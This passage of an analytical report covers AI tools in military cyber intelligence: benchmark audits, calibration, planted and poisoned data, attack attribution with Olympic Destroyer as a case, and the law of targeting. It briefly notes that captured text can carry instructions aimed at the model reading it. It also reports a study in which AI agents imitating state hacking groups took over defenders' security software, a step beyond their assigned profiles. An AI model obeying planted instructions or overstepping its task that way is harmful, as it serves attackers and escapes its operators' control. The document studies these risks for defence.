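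The claim that the models are inconsistent also needs qualifying. Mezzi and colleagues repeated each task ten times with settings that should produce identical answers. For extraction, the intervals around the average scores were mostly no more than 0.01 wide and never more than 0.03. For questions that the models had to answer from memory, they were up to 0.06 wide. These intervals are narrow, but a stable average can hide individual answers that change between runs, and those answers matter more than the average to an analyst asking about one vulnerability.

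All three models are now old, and so is CTIBench (Alam and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark that many later studies started from. It tests models with multiple-choice questions and tasks such as matching a vulnerability to its underlying weakness. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *CyberThreat-Eval* that analysts rarely work that way. They built their own test from the daily work of a large technology company's threat-intelligence division.

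In a study published in March 2026, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o and o3-mini on tasks that included triage, deciding which of 488 articles deserved an analyst's time. Working from short descriptions, GPT-4o accepted 99 per cent of the articles that the experts would have accepted, but only 36 per cent of the articles it accepted were worth keeping. It also had trouble matching behaviour to entries in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, with a precision of 0.28 and a recall of 0.23. In one case a model mistook the identifier of a software update for the fingerprint of a malicious file, an error that could send an investigation in the wrong direction. Both models are general-purpose and were already behind the frontier when the study was published.

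*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audits eight cyber security benchmarks and reports scores for newer models. The table gives a selection of its results, in per cent, after the researchers standardised how they ran and marked the tests. AthenaBench is a larger benchmark from 2025 with tasks similar to those in CTIBench.

| Task | Benchmark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
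|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge | CTIBench | 78.5 | 84.1 |
| Match a vulnerability to its weakness | CTIBench | 74.2 | 75.4 |
| Match a vulnerability to its weakness | AthenaBench | 71.5 | 73.6 |
| Identify attack techniques | CTIBench | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| Identify attack techniques | AthenaBench | 66.4 | 79.2 |
| Choose countermeasures | AthenaBench | 41.4 | 59.6 |

The same two models score very poorly at identifying techniques on one benchmark and fairly well on the other, so the gap probably comes from how the two benchmarks set and grade the task. Tests of attribution show similar gaps.

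Some of the original scores were wrong because of errors in the test setup. On the SecEval benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 0.3 per cent because the test script limited answers to five tokens (pieces of text), a lower limit than the supplier's service accepts. Every request failed, but the marking software counted a few letters in the error messages as correct answers. With a higher limit, the model scored 81.4 per cent. An official who compared products on published scores could have rejected the better model because of this error.

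*CTI-REALM* (2026) comes closer to operational work by testing whether AI agents can turn threat intelligence into rules that detect an attack. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.64, followed by GPT-5 at 0.57 and the older GPT-4.1 at 0.42. Newer models generally did better, but GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-5 at the same setting, and letting GPT-5 reason more did not clearly help. The interval around the top score runs from 0.56 to 0.71, so the order among the leading models is uncertain.

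### How sure the report should be

None of these tools will be right every time, so a commander needs to know which outputs to doubt. Calibration is meant to show this. If a calibrated tool assigns 70 per cent confidence to each of a hundred statements, about 70 of them will be true.

The Brier score measures the error in stated probabilities. It is the average squared difference between each statement's probability and its outcome (1 if the statement was true, 0 if it was false), so a perfect score is zero. If a tool lists ten machines that the intruder reached, with 90 per cent confidence for each, and investigators later confirm six, the tool's score is 0.33, assuming the intruder did not reach the other four.

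| Confidence the tool gives | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 | 0.33 |
| 50% for all ten | (10 × 0.5²) / 10 | 0.25 |
| 60% for all ten | (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 | 0.24 |
| 90% for the six real ones, 10% for the rest | (10 × 0.1²) / 10 | 0.01 |

The overconfident tool scores worse than one that gives even odds every time. A tool that always gives 60 per cent is perfectly calibrated, because its answers match the facts on average, but it doesn't help anyone decide which machine to examine first. The tool in the last row is slightly underconfident but far more useful. A tool therefore needs some ability to tell true statements from false ones as well as good calibration.

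Mezzi and colleagues measured calibration only for GPT-4o, using the Brier score and the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. When GPT-4o extracted information without examples, this error ranged from 0.13 for methods of attack to 0.28 for vulnerabilities. Its Brier score for vulnerabilities was 0.32, almost as bad as the overconfident tool's 0.33.

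They measured confidence using the probabilities that the model assigned to each piece of its answer. Some hosted services do not provide these probabilities, including those that Berriche and colleagues used to run GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A staff that relies on such a service has to use the confidence the model writes into its answer, or repeat the question and count how often the answers agree. Either method needs its own calibration test on the kind of question the staff asks.

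The analyst then has to put the probability into words. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the standard for analysis across the US intelligence agencies, assigns a probability range to each of seven sets of terms.

| Wording | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
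| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgement, which depends on the sources and reasoning behind it, and forbids combining the two in one sentence. An analyst can judge an event likely but have low confidence if the only evidence is one old log. A tool that outputs a single percentage does not show likelihood and confidence separately.

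Overconfidence changes the wording that reaches the commander. The tool in the example would have produced "very likely" for machines where "likely" was accurate. Chains of reasoning can cause a similar problem. If a conclusion depends on three independent claims, each with a probability of 85 per cent, each claim is "very likely" but the conclusion is only "likely", because the probability that all three are true is 61 per cent. A summary that calls the conclusion "very likely" overstates it, even though no individual claim was wrong.

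An AI system should sometimes abstain, which means withholding an answer when its confidence is too low or the evidence is missing. Suppose a tool answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. If it withholds the 30 answers with the lowest confidence, and 14 of those were wrong, only 6 of the remaining 70 are wrong, and the error rate drops from 20 to about 9 per cent. This works only if the mistakes cluster among the low-confidence answers. It also leaves 30 questions for an analyst who may already be short of time.

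An accuracy figure needs to come with the share of questions answered, because a tool can score highly while answering very few. Berriche and colleagues came across an extreme case in one CTIBench task, where Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct. The benchmark excluded unreadable answers and scored the model at 100 per cent, but its score across all 1,000 questions was 0.2 per cent.

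### When the network changes

A tool's test results may not hold under distribution shift, which is a difference between the data used to train or test the tool and the data it processes in use. Panoptic Junction's prototype ran on American military networks, where the Army can look up how a system is built. A tool that performed well there could do much worse on a foreign telecom provider's network, where the equipment, administrators' habits and ordinary traffic are all different.

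War changes what normal network activity looks like. In the invented case, the hospital may send many more patient records to other hospitals after an air raid, and the provider's engineers may log in at odd hours to repair damage. A detector trained on peacetime traffic could flag all of this. Even a small rise in the false-alarm rate makes alerts much less reliable. If that rate rises from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent in the earlier example and the detection rate stays the same, the share of alerts that are correct falls from 47 to about 8 per cent.

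In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) trace many of the models' failures to the threat intelligence itself, which is fragmented, partly crowdsourced and unstable over time. They consider this a bigger obstacle than general weaknesses such as hallucination. The reports that Mezzi and colleagues studied cover campaigns from 2008 to 2020, which were probably in the models' training data, so results could be worse on a campaign that began last week.

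Users can watch for shift without knowing its cause. If analysts confirmed 40 per cent of a tool's alerts last month and 10 per cent this month, something has changed, and the old calibration figures no longer apply. Checking takes labour because someone has to investigate properly both a sample of alerts and a sample of events the tool did not flag. The second sample is easy to skip, but only it can reveal missed attacks.

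### When the enemy supplies the data

An adversary has reasons to falsify the data that analysts use. Planted data are false traces that an adversary leaves where sensors or analysts will find them. Poisoned data are false or manipulated items in a model's training data or in a reference collection that a tool consults. Text can also contain instructions aimed at the model that reads it, so a tool that processes captured documents has to treat their contents as evidence, not as instructions.

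Mezzi and colleagues left such attacks out of their study, reasoning that the models had serious problems even without them. Most of the benchmark scores above are likewise of little use for judging how models handle deception, because the tests draw on published reports and catalogues rather than material an adversary prepared for the model.

Deception also makes average error rates less useful. Suppose a tool was right about 98 per cent of routers in a fair test. An enemy who falsifies records will not choose routers at random. If the false records concern the two routers that carry the military link, the test result gives almost no assurance about them, and the tool may report the false picture with high confidence because the records are so clear. In the invented operation, the enemy could make the hospital appear to use a different router to provoke an attack that causes a scandal, or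 make military traffic look like the hospital's to prevent an attack.

A current US Army initiative would deploy AI agents for deception, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Pugh explained that the agents would lure attackers away from the Army's most valuable systems and make them use up their computing budget elsewhere, The Vanguard USA reported. An armed force that expects this tactic to work against an adversary's AI should expect adversaries to try it too.

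The main defence, long used in intelligence work, is to seek evidence from independent sources. An enemy would find it hard to falsify a network diagram, a sample of live traffic and an engineer's account of the hospital's connections all at once. Three threat reports that copied the same original count as one source, even if a summary cites all three. Software can help by recording where each item came from, when, and who handled it. Testers can also insert known false items into a tool's data and count how many reach the summary. A low count offers some reassurance, but only about the kinds of deception the testers thought of.

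### Whether retrieval, citations and newer models solve the problem

Supporters of these tools can reasonably answer much of this by pointing to retrieval. Software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model, which can cite a source for each claim, so analysts no longer need to rely on the model's memory. The models are also improving quickly, so results from GPT-4o are a poor guide to what an analyst can use today.

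The evidence supports part of that reply. Mezzi and colleagues tested models without worked examples on naming the vulnerabilities that a group had exploited. Recall was at most 0.17 when the models worked from memory and at least 0.87 when they were given the report. The newer models on *CTI-REALM* clearly beat GPT-4.1. Meng and colleagues found that defences aimed at particular kinds of failure significantly reduced failure rates. Chen and colleagues describe a system already in use at their company that retrieves material, checks technical details against outside databases and gives experts a cited draft to correct.

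However, retrieval can't remove errors that a model makes while reading. The models that misidentified vulnerabilities and methods of attack in the 350 reports had the full text. The much newer models that Vasan and colleagues tested also had the evidence, but they still missed many of the indicators and made claims that the evidence did not support. Retrieval also doesn't fill gaps in collection. If the staff's map is three weeks old, a model can retrieve it and cite it correctly but will still miss any changes since then.

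A citation is useful mostly because it lets an analyst find the original record in seconds, but someone still has to read the record and decide whether it supports the claim. *DeepFaith* (2026), which proposes incident reports built from structured evidence, cites earlier work by Kramer and colleagues in which fully automatic incident summaries often left out key details and added factual errors. Summaries produced with a person involved were more reliable. However, that person can come to trust the machine too much, and a neat row of citations may make this more likely.

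*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) distinguishes drafting a report from producing verified intelligence. Verified intelligence needs traceable claims, calibrated confidence, open acknowledgement of conflicts between sources, and an analyst who checks for errors and hostile content. None of the studies it reviewed showed a language model meeting the whole standard. Current models can draft well, and drafting takes most of the time in many offices, so the tools are probably worth having for that even if they never meet the standard alone.

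For the invented operation, a report that met this standard might be quite short. It could state that the two routers very likely carry the military link, based on traffic from the past three days and a separate human source. It would add that one record places the hospital on another router, but that a traffic sample contradicts this record, which the analysts suspect somebody altered. It would mark whether the hospital has a second connection as "unknown" and note who is trying to find out and by when.

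## Judging who carried out a cyber operation

The commander also wants to know who broke into the task force's supply system from one of the provider's addresses. If it was the enemy, the enemy may know when the transport aircraft will fly. If it was the intelligence service of a country outside the war, the task force has a diplomatic problem with that country.

Judging who carried out a cyber operation involves three questions: which machines the intruder used, which people operated them, and which state, if any, is responsible for those people. The provider's address helps answer only the first, since the person using it could be an enemy soldier, a third country's contractor or a criminal working alone.

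Analysts can easily answer one of these questions and believe they have answered another. *Act and Actor Attribution in Cyberspace* (2014) describes a wave of attacks on large American banks. A group called the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters claimed responsibility, researchers disagreed about the claim, and Senator Joe Lieberman blamed Iran. The group and the senator could both have been right, because a group can act on a state's behalf. *Honing Cyber Attribution* proposes checking the technical evidence against an estimate of how inclined a state is to delegate in this way.

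### The tactical, operational and strategic levels

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three levels. At the tactical level, investigators establish how the intrusion worked. At the operational level, analysts combine those findings with other intelligence and develop competing hypotheses about the kind of operation and the attacker's profile. At the strategic level, senior officials judge who is responsible and why, and look for weaknesses in the analysis. The levels roughly follow the questions about machines, people and states, though a clue about a person can turn up at any level.

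Uncertainty tends to grow as the analysis moves from technical to political questions. A log can prove that somebody copied a file at 03:12, but it doesn't record why, and more technical detail won't necessarily reveal the motive.

Using more kinds of sources usually helps with attribution. In 1998, American investigators discovered a long series of intrusions, which they called Moonlight Maze, into the Pentagon, NASA and other agencies. They started with digital traces, then added intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked old overhead images of suspect buildings to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment there. Using all this evidence, they attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

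Rid and Buchanan conclude that no technical routine can fully automate attribution. They wrote before today's language models, which can do much of the reading at the tactical level but can't supply evidence that wasn't collected.

### Which evidence an adversary can imitate

A false flag is an operation that the attacker makes look like someone else's. Some kinds of evidence are much easier to fake than others.

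| Evidence | What it can show | How easily an adversary can imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Shared authors, suppliers or tools | Easily if the code is public; with difficulty if only one group has the source code |
| Infrastructure | Links between operations, customer records at a hosting company | Fairly easily for rented servers; with difficulty for machines the other group owns |
| Behaviour | Working hours, habits, preferred techniques | Easily |
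| Language | The authors' languages and their computers' settings | Fairly easily |
| Motive | Who stood to gain | Nobody can forge another state's interests, but an adversary can choose a target that fits them |
| Signals and human intelligence | Who gave the order and who carried it out | With difficulty, though sources can lie and officers can stage a conversation |

Working hours are useful but weak evidence of who carried out an operation. Five Chinese officers whom the United States indicted in 2014 had set their servers to go quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, in line with business hours in Shanghai. Investigators often use such patterns to support a theory, but Rid and Buchanan consider them easy to fake. They make a similar point about language. Careto, spyware that Kaspersky described in 2014, contained Spanish slang that a foreigner would be unlikely to use, but a forger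 could look it up.

Capability is harder to imitate, although a skilled group can pretend to be less capable than it is. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, required detailed knowledge of those machines and a place to test it on them. Few governments and probably no private group could have managed that.

Code, behaviour and language are also the easiest evidence for staff to give an AI tool, because they are digital and plentiful. But a tool that uses only this evidence relies on the clues an adversary can plant most easily.

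### What a planted clue does to the odds

In the supply-system case, the staff suspect either the enemy's military cyber unit (A) or the third country's intelligence service (B), and consider them equally likely. Investigators then find a distinctive piece of code that appears in 80 per cent of A's operations and 4 per cent of B's.

Under Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if A carried out the operation divided by its probability if B did. The ratio here is 80/4, or 20. Even odds therefore become 20 to 1, which makes the probability that A did it about 95 per cent.

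But B may want the task force to blame A. If B plants the code in 30 per cent of its operations, and the code appears anyway in 4 per cent of the rest, it appears in 32.8 per cent of B's operations overall (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.04). The ratio then falls to 2.4, and the probability that A was responsible falls to about 71 per cent. In American intelligence wording, the judgement drops from "almost certain" to "likely".

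| Case | Code appears in A's operations | Code appears in B's operations | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it was A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B never plants the code | 80% | 4% | 20 | 95% |
| B plants it in 30% of operations | 80% | 32.8% | 2.4 | 71% |
| The same, but analysts count the clue three times | 80% | 32.8% | 14.5 | 94% |
| B plants it in 60% of operations | 80% | 61.6% | 1.3 | 56% |

The third row shows the effect of treating reports that share a source as independent. Three companies publish reports blaming A, all based on the same code sample. An analyst who applies the ratio once for each report gets 94 per cent, although the evidence supports only 71 per cent. Summarising software can easily make this mistake because the reports have different authors and wording.

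The result also depends on the starting odds. A staff at war will probably suspect the enemy from the start. If they begin 90 per cent sure it was A, the same doubtful clue raises their confidence to 96 per cent. Rid and Buchanan warn that analysts and managers tend to produce the findings they expect, and that organisations can amplify this tendency as reports move upwards.

Nobody knows the planting rate well, since successful forgeries stay undiscovered. A tool that learns from past cases can estimate the 80 and 4 per cent figures, but it has little data for estimating the 30 per cent. If earlier forgeries fooled the people who labelled those cases, the first two figures are wrong as well. Staff should therefore see the result for several planting rates. Even if the code never appeared in B's operations by accident, a planting rate of 30 per cent would limit A's probability to about 73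 per cent.

### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, a cyber attack disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The Games' website went down, ticket holders couldn't print their tickets, and reporters lost their wireless connection. Talos, the threat research group of the technology company Cisco, identified the malware as Olympic Destroyer, but with only moderate confidence.

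Within days, research teams had found features that pointed to groups from China, Russia and North Korea, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn. Talos examined the main clues and found a problem with most of them. (APT, in the names below, stands for "advanced persistent threat", a label for long-running hacking groups.)

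| Clue | Suspect | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A file name and a way of erasing files | Lazarus, a North Korean group | Public reports had described both |
| 18.5 per cent of the code in common with a password-stealing tool | APT3, a Chinese group | That tool derives from Mimikatz, which anyone can download |
| A function for generating encryption keys | APT10, another Chinese group | Previously seen only in APT10's malware, so either a slip or a plant |
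| Similar methods and some unused fragments of code | The makers of NotPetya, destructive malware from 2017 | The fragments match a public example, and may be a trap or an unfinished feature |

The APT3 clue was a resemblance between two programs that had both borrowed from a third, so it was weak evidence of whether the same people wrote them. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), published five days after the attack, suggested that such a mixture of overlaps might be a sign of a false flag.

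The clue that looked by far the strongest was a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools leave in each program, listing the tools that built it. The record in Olympic Destroyer's file-erasing component matched known Lazarus malware exactly and appeared in no other file in Kaspersky's database, SecurityWeek reported. But Kaspersky's researchers explain on their blog, Securelist, that the record listed a much older version of the tools, while the program contained start-up code that only the 2010 version produces, so somebody had copied the record from Lazarus malware.

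A second sample supported this conclusion. Its timestamp, if genuine, dates it to less than two hours after the attack on hotels in Pyeongchang, and its build record appears authentic. The attackers were probably in a hurry and forgot to forge the record.

Even with Lazarus cleared, Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* called attribution an open question. It noted that the attackers had used a VPN service and a hosting company that the Russian-speaking group Sofacy had also used. This was a weak clue because other customers used them too.

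Governments named a culprit 32 months after the attack. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) blamed Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and accused it of posing as North Korean and Chinese hackers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had "high confidence" that the unit was "almost certainly (95%+)" responsible. This assessment combines confidence and likelihood in one sentence, which the American directive forbids.

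On the same day, American officials announced charges against six officers of the unit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) accuses two of them of writing parts of Olympic Destroyer and presents the campaign as a response to the ban on Russian athletes competing under their flag. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the indictment also alleges that the hackers made the code look like the work of Lazarus.

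This is the best public answer to all three questions. But the British and American findings should not count as independent, because the U.S. Department of Justice thanked Britain's intelligence services and Talos for their help. No court had tested the charges when officials announced them, and neither government's announcement includes the evidence linking the officers to the code. If the governments are right, the Sofacy clue pointed to the right agency but the wrong unit, because researchers usually identify Sofacy with the GRU's Unit 26165.

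A tool that only matched fingerprints would have named Lazarus with high confidence. The researchers exposed the forgery by checking whether the fingerprint was consistent with the rest of the file. Software can run many such checks quickly, and this may be a better use for AI than naming the group responsible.

### How well AI systems name the attacker

Two studies tested language models on attribution. *AURA* (2025) asked models to choose from more than 150 groups in the ATT&CK catalogue and, separately, to name the country. *CyLens* (2025) compared general models with smaller ones that its developers had specialised for threat intelligence. The 2026 audit by Berriche and colleagues tested newer models on two benchmarks, with strict marking.

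| Study | Model | Task | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AURA* | GPT-4o | Name the group, one guess | 63% |
| *AURA* | GPT-4o | Name the group, two guesses | 73% |
| *AURA* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Name the country, one guess | 83% |
| *AURA* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Name the country, two guesses | 100% |
| *CyLens* | GPT-4o | Name the threat actor | 40% |
| *CyLens* | CyLens-8B (specialised) | Name the threat actor | 84% |
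| Berriche and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Attribution on CTIBench | 74% |
| Berriche and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Attribution on AthenaBench | 33% |
| Berriche and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Attribution on CTIBench | 86% |
| Berriche and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Attribution on AthenaBench | 47% |

Choosing the right group out of 150 nearly two times in three is much better than chance. But the test may have had only 30 cases, since all of *AURA*'s percentages are exact thirtieths. If 19 of 30 answers were right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 78 per cent. Naming the country is also easier than it sounds, since public catalogues assign most state-backed groups to a handful of countries.

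Tests of newer models have not settled the matter, because the models' scores roughly halve from one benchmark to the other. Grading probably explains much of the gap, as it does in the tests on attack techniques. Berriche and colleagues note, for example, that the two benchmarks treat aliases differently. Unit 74455 has at least nine public names, so a marking program that doesn't recognise "Voodoo Bear" as another name for "Sandworm" will mark a correct answer wrong.

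Some tests also mix up the three questions. In one *CyLens* case, OpenAI's o1 called the attacker an "outside attacker" when the expected answer was Mirai. Mirai is a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that several different people could operate. The model's answer was too vague to be useful, but the expected answer didn't name a person or a state either.

Training data could inflate any of these scores, because models learn from the public web, where companies and governments publish their attributions. A model that attributes Olympic Destroyer correctly today may be repeating the 2020 announcements, so its answer is weak evidence of how it would have done in February 2018. A fairer test would use incidents that became public only after the model's training ended, with the names of the malware and victims removed.

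A system that must choose from a catalogue of known groups will also be wrong about any group that isn't in it. If 30 of 100 intrusions come from such groups, and the system is right about 80 per cent of the rest, its overall accuracy is 56 per cent. Even the fairly broad dataset that Mezzi and colleagues used covers only 86 of the 163 groups that ATT&CK listed. The "correct" answers used to score a system are earlier analysts' judgements, so if a forgery misled those analysts, a system that makes the same mistake is scored as correct.

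Meng and colleagues divide attribution into smaller tasks, including spotting false flags and explaining which evidence matters most. The division is sensible, but they score the explanations with BLEU, which counts the word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer. An explanation that sounds right can therefore score well even if it weighs the evidence badly.

### Whether shared AI tools make groups harder to tell apart

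If many groups use the same few AI models, their operations may start to look alike. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 imitate five groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea, using the groups' public ATT&CK profiles. In 20 runs, the agents attacked two practice networks defended by another AI system.

All five imitations opened with the same techniques in every run. In eight of the ten runs on the easier network, the agents also took over the defenders' security software, a step none of the profiles mentioned. An analyst who saw only this behaviour couldn't have told the groups apart. On the better-protected network the defence held, and some runs left traces of only three techniques, so a successful defence can leave less evidence for attribution.

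Agents that got further began to differ in ways that fitted their assigned groups. On the easier network, 55 to 80 per cent of the techniques the researchers observed appeared in the assigned group's official profile. Balassone and colleagues conclude that one person with the right AI tools could now pass for a state's hackers.

The title overstates the results by describing a "collapse" of attribution by technique. ATT&CK lists many common techniques under several groups, so matching one profile doesn't rule out another. Analysts recognise real groups partly by their custom malware and how they cover their tracks, but the imitations used no custom malware and did little to hide their activity. The imitations also began in similar ways partly because the experiment gave them all the same model, tools and starting conditions. Alias Robotics, which led the study, also develops AI security products.

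Shared tools made attribution harder long before AI. Rid and Buchanan noted in 2014 that some code was so common that it no longer helped to identify an attacker. People still choose the targets, and their choices can reveal a motive. Using AI can also create new evidence, since a supplier may have account records for groups that use its models, as Google's report on hostile use of Gemini suggests. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own machines leaves no such records.

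AI probably makes imitation easier. If that raised B's planting rate from 30 to 60 per cent, the distinctive code in the supply system would be almost worthless as evidence, as the last row of the odds table shows. Evidence from human sources and intercepted communications would lose much less of its value.

### How certain a state needs to be

How confident a state needs to be about who carried out an operation depends on how it plans to respond. If acting against the wrong party would do harm *W*, and failing to act against the right one would do harm *M*, acting is worthwhile once the probability of having the right party exceeds *W* / (*W* + *M*). The values of *W* and *M* in this table are invented.

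| Response | Question the staff must answer | Harm if they are wrong | *W* : *M* | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn other defenders about an address | Which machines? | Defenders block some harmless traffic | 1 : 9 | 10% |
| Accuse a state publicly | Which people, and for which state? | Lost credibility, damaged relations | 4 : 1 | 80% |
| Take countermeasures | Which state is legally responsible? | Harm to an innocent state | 19 : 1 | 95% |
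| Respond with armed force | Which state, and was it an armed attack? | Deaths, perhaps a new war | 99 : 1 | 99% |

At 71 per cent, the staff could only issue the warning. However, the formula has a weakness in grave cases, because fear of doing nothing raises *M* and so lowers the threshold when a mistake would also be most dangerous. Time pressure has the same effect. Rid and Buchanan observe that political events can outpace an investigation, and that governments decide when attribution is good enough to act on.

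International law has more detailed rules on when a state is responsible for an operation than on how to prove it. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, such as a military intelligence unit, and of private hackers who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Courts have disagreed about how much control is enough. An injured state can respond with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to press another state to stop a wrong. These are lawful only against the responsible state, so a state that takes them against the wrong one breaks international law itself.

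Armed self-defence requires an armed attack, and the state that uses force must prove who carried out that attack. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the International Court of Justice considered whether Iran had laid the mine that damaged an American warship. It called the evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and the United States failed to prove its claim. No treaty defines "conclusive" as a percentage. A UN group of government experts agreed in 2015 that states should substantiate public accusations, but did not settle how. Britain holds that states have no legal duty to publish their evidence. An American criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but that standard applies to individuals, not states.

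Governments have made accusations despite these gaps. Egloff writes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that attribution remains tedious, but that states have become better at it and have attributed much of the significant activity.

In the invented case the two states are already at war, so the commander doesn't need to prove a new armed attack before acting against enemy forces. Identifying who carried out the operation matters more if suspicion falls on the third country. Even if the staff were certain that the enemy used the provider's server, they would still have to verify separately whether the provider's equipment is a lawful target. Pouw and Pijpers add in their Lieber Institute article that proxies and anonymising services make it hard to connect that equipment to a particular state or unit.

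### What an attribution system should report

An attribution system should give the commander rival hypotheses, with the evidence for and against each. In the supply-system case, the staff could start with a 40 per cent chance that A was responsible, a 40 per cent chance that B was, and a 20 per cent chance that neither was. They assume that an unlisted group would leave the distinctive code 20 per cent of the time, and that B plants it at the 30 per cent rate.

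| Hypothesis | Evidence for | Evidence against or missing | Probability from the code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the enemy's military cyber unit | The code is typical of A | B could have copied it; no intercepted message mentions the break-in | 65% |
| B, the third country's intelligence service | B has planted other groups' code before | No known interest in the transport flights | 27% |
| Someone else | Anyone can rent a server from the provider | They would have had to obtain the code | 8% |

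Each item of evidence needs its original source beside it. The system should also show how the probabilities change if a clue is forged, and which missing evidence would change them most. For a serious decision, a second team can review the case without seeing the first team's conclusion.

"Someone else" is a hypothesis, while "unknown" means that no hypothesis has enough support for the decision at hand. The system needs to be able to answer each of the three questions separately. Here it could report that the intruder very likely used a rented server at the provider, that the people involved are unknown, and that the responsible state is also unknown, though A is the leading suspect. It could add that the provider's customer records, which the task force has not yet obtained, might identify who rented the server.

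## Choosing targets and estimating civilian harm

The task force can slow the telecom link without knowing who broke into its supply system, but it first has to show that the two routers are a lawful target and that the harm to the hospital's patients would not be excessive. AI can help by reading network maps, tracing what depends on a router and forecasting outages, but it can't decide how much civilian harm a military gain justifies.

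The main legal rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its targeting rules as customary law.

The principle of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A router that carried air-defence orders last month may therefore no longer be a military objective by the time of the attack.

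The principle of proportionality limits attacks on lawful targets. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Maathuis, Pieters and van den Berg report in *Decision support model for effects estimation and proportionality assessment for targeting* (2020) that military legal advisers read "excessive" in several ways, from an imbalance that is unreasonable to one that shocks the conscience.

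Article 57 also requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. Before an attack, planners must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose means that keep civilian harm low. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it proves unlawful. Queguiner notes in an article on the Red Cross's website that these duties extend only to what is feasible.

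### Whether slowing a link is an attack

Most of these duties apply only to attacks. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", and lawyers judge violence by its effects, so an operation is an attack if planners can reasonably expect it to kill or injure people or to damage or destroy objects. A router that slows down for six hours and then recovers suffers no physical damage, so the staff need to know whether a loss of function counts as damage.

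States disagree about whether a cyber operation must cause physical damage to count as an attack under international humanitarian law. Denmark, Israel and Peru hold that it must. Bolivia, Ecuador, France, Germany, Guatemala, Japan and New Zealand accept that disabling a target can be enough, according to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, a reference page hosted by the Tallinn cyber defence centre. ComplexDiscovery's *When Hacktivists Join the Fight* also lists Austria, Costa Rica, Ireland and Italy among the states that accept loss of function. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) agrees with them and, according to the Cyber Law Toolkit, counts any operation meant to disable a computer or network as an attack, whether the means are digital or physical. The ICRC's opinion carries weight with many governments but does not bind them.

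The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) sets out independent experts' views on how existing law applies to cyber operations. Most of the experts counted a loss of function as damage if repair meant replacing physical parts. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 28* applies this test to an invented operation that would ruin a state's military command consoles and some civilian ones. The owners would have to replace the consoles, so under the majority's approach the operation would count as an attack.

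The dispute also covers whether digital data counts as an object. Under the restrictive interpretation of the law, it generally does not, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. On that view, wiping a hospital's records would not in itself damage a civilian object. UNIDIR warns that the lack of clarity could weaken the protection of civilians.

The table applies three readings to possible outcomes of the invented operation, assuming that the staff expect no deaths or injuries.

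| Reading of "attack" | Link runs at a tenth of its capacity for six hours | Routers fail until someone replaces parts | Hospital records disappear but the machines still run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical damage only (Denmark, Israel, Peru) | No | Only if the failure counts as physical damage | No |
| Tallinn majority | No | Yes | Generally no |
| Loss of function (ICRC, France, Germany, Japan and others) | Unclear, since the link still works | Yes | Probably, if the records system can no longer do its job |

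Deaths and injuries, including indirect ones that planners can foresee, count under every interpretation of the law. If a slow network link delays an ambulance, a patient may die. The staff therefore have to estimate the harm to the hospital before they can tell whether the rule requiring that estimate applies, so the safest course is to make the estimate in every case.

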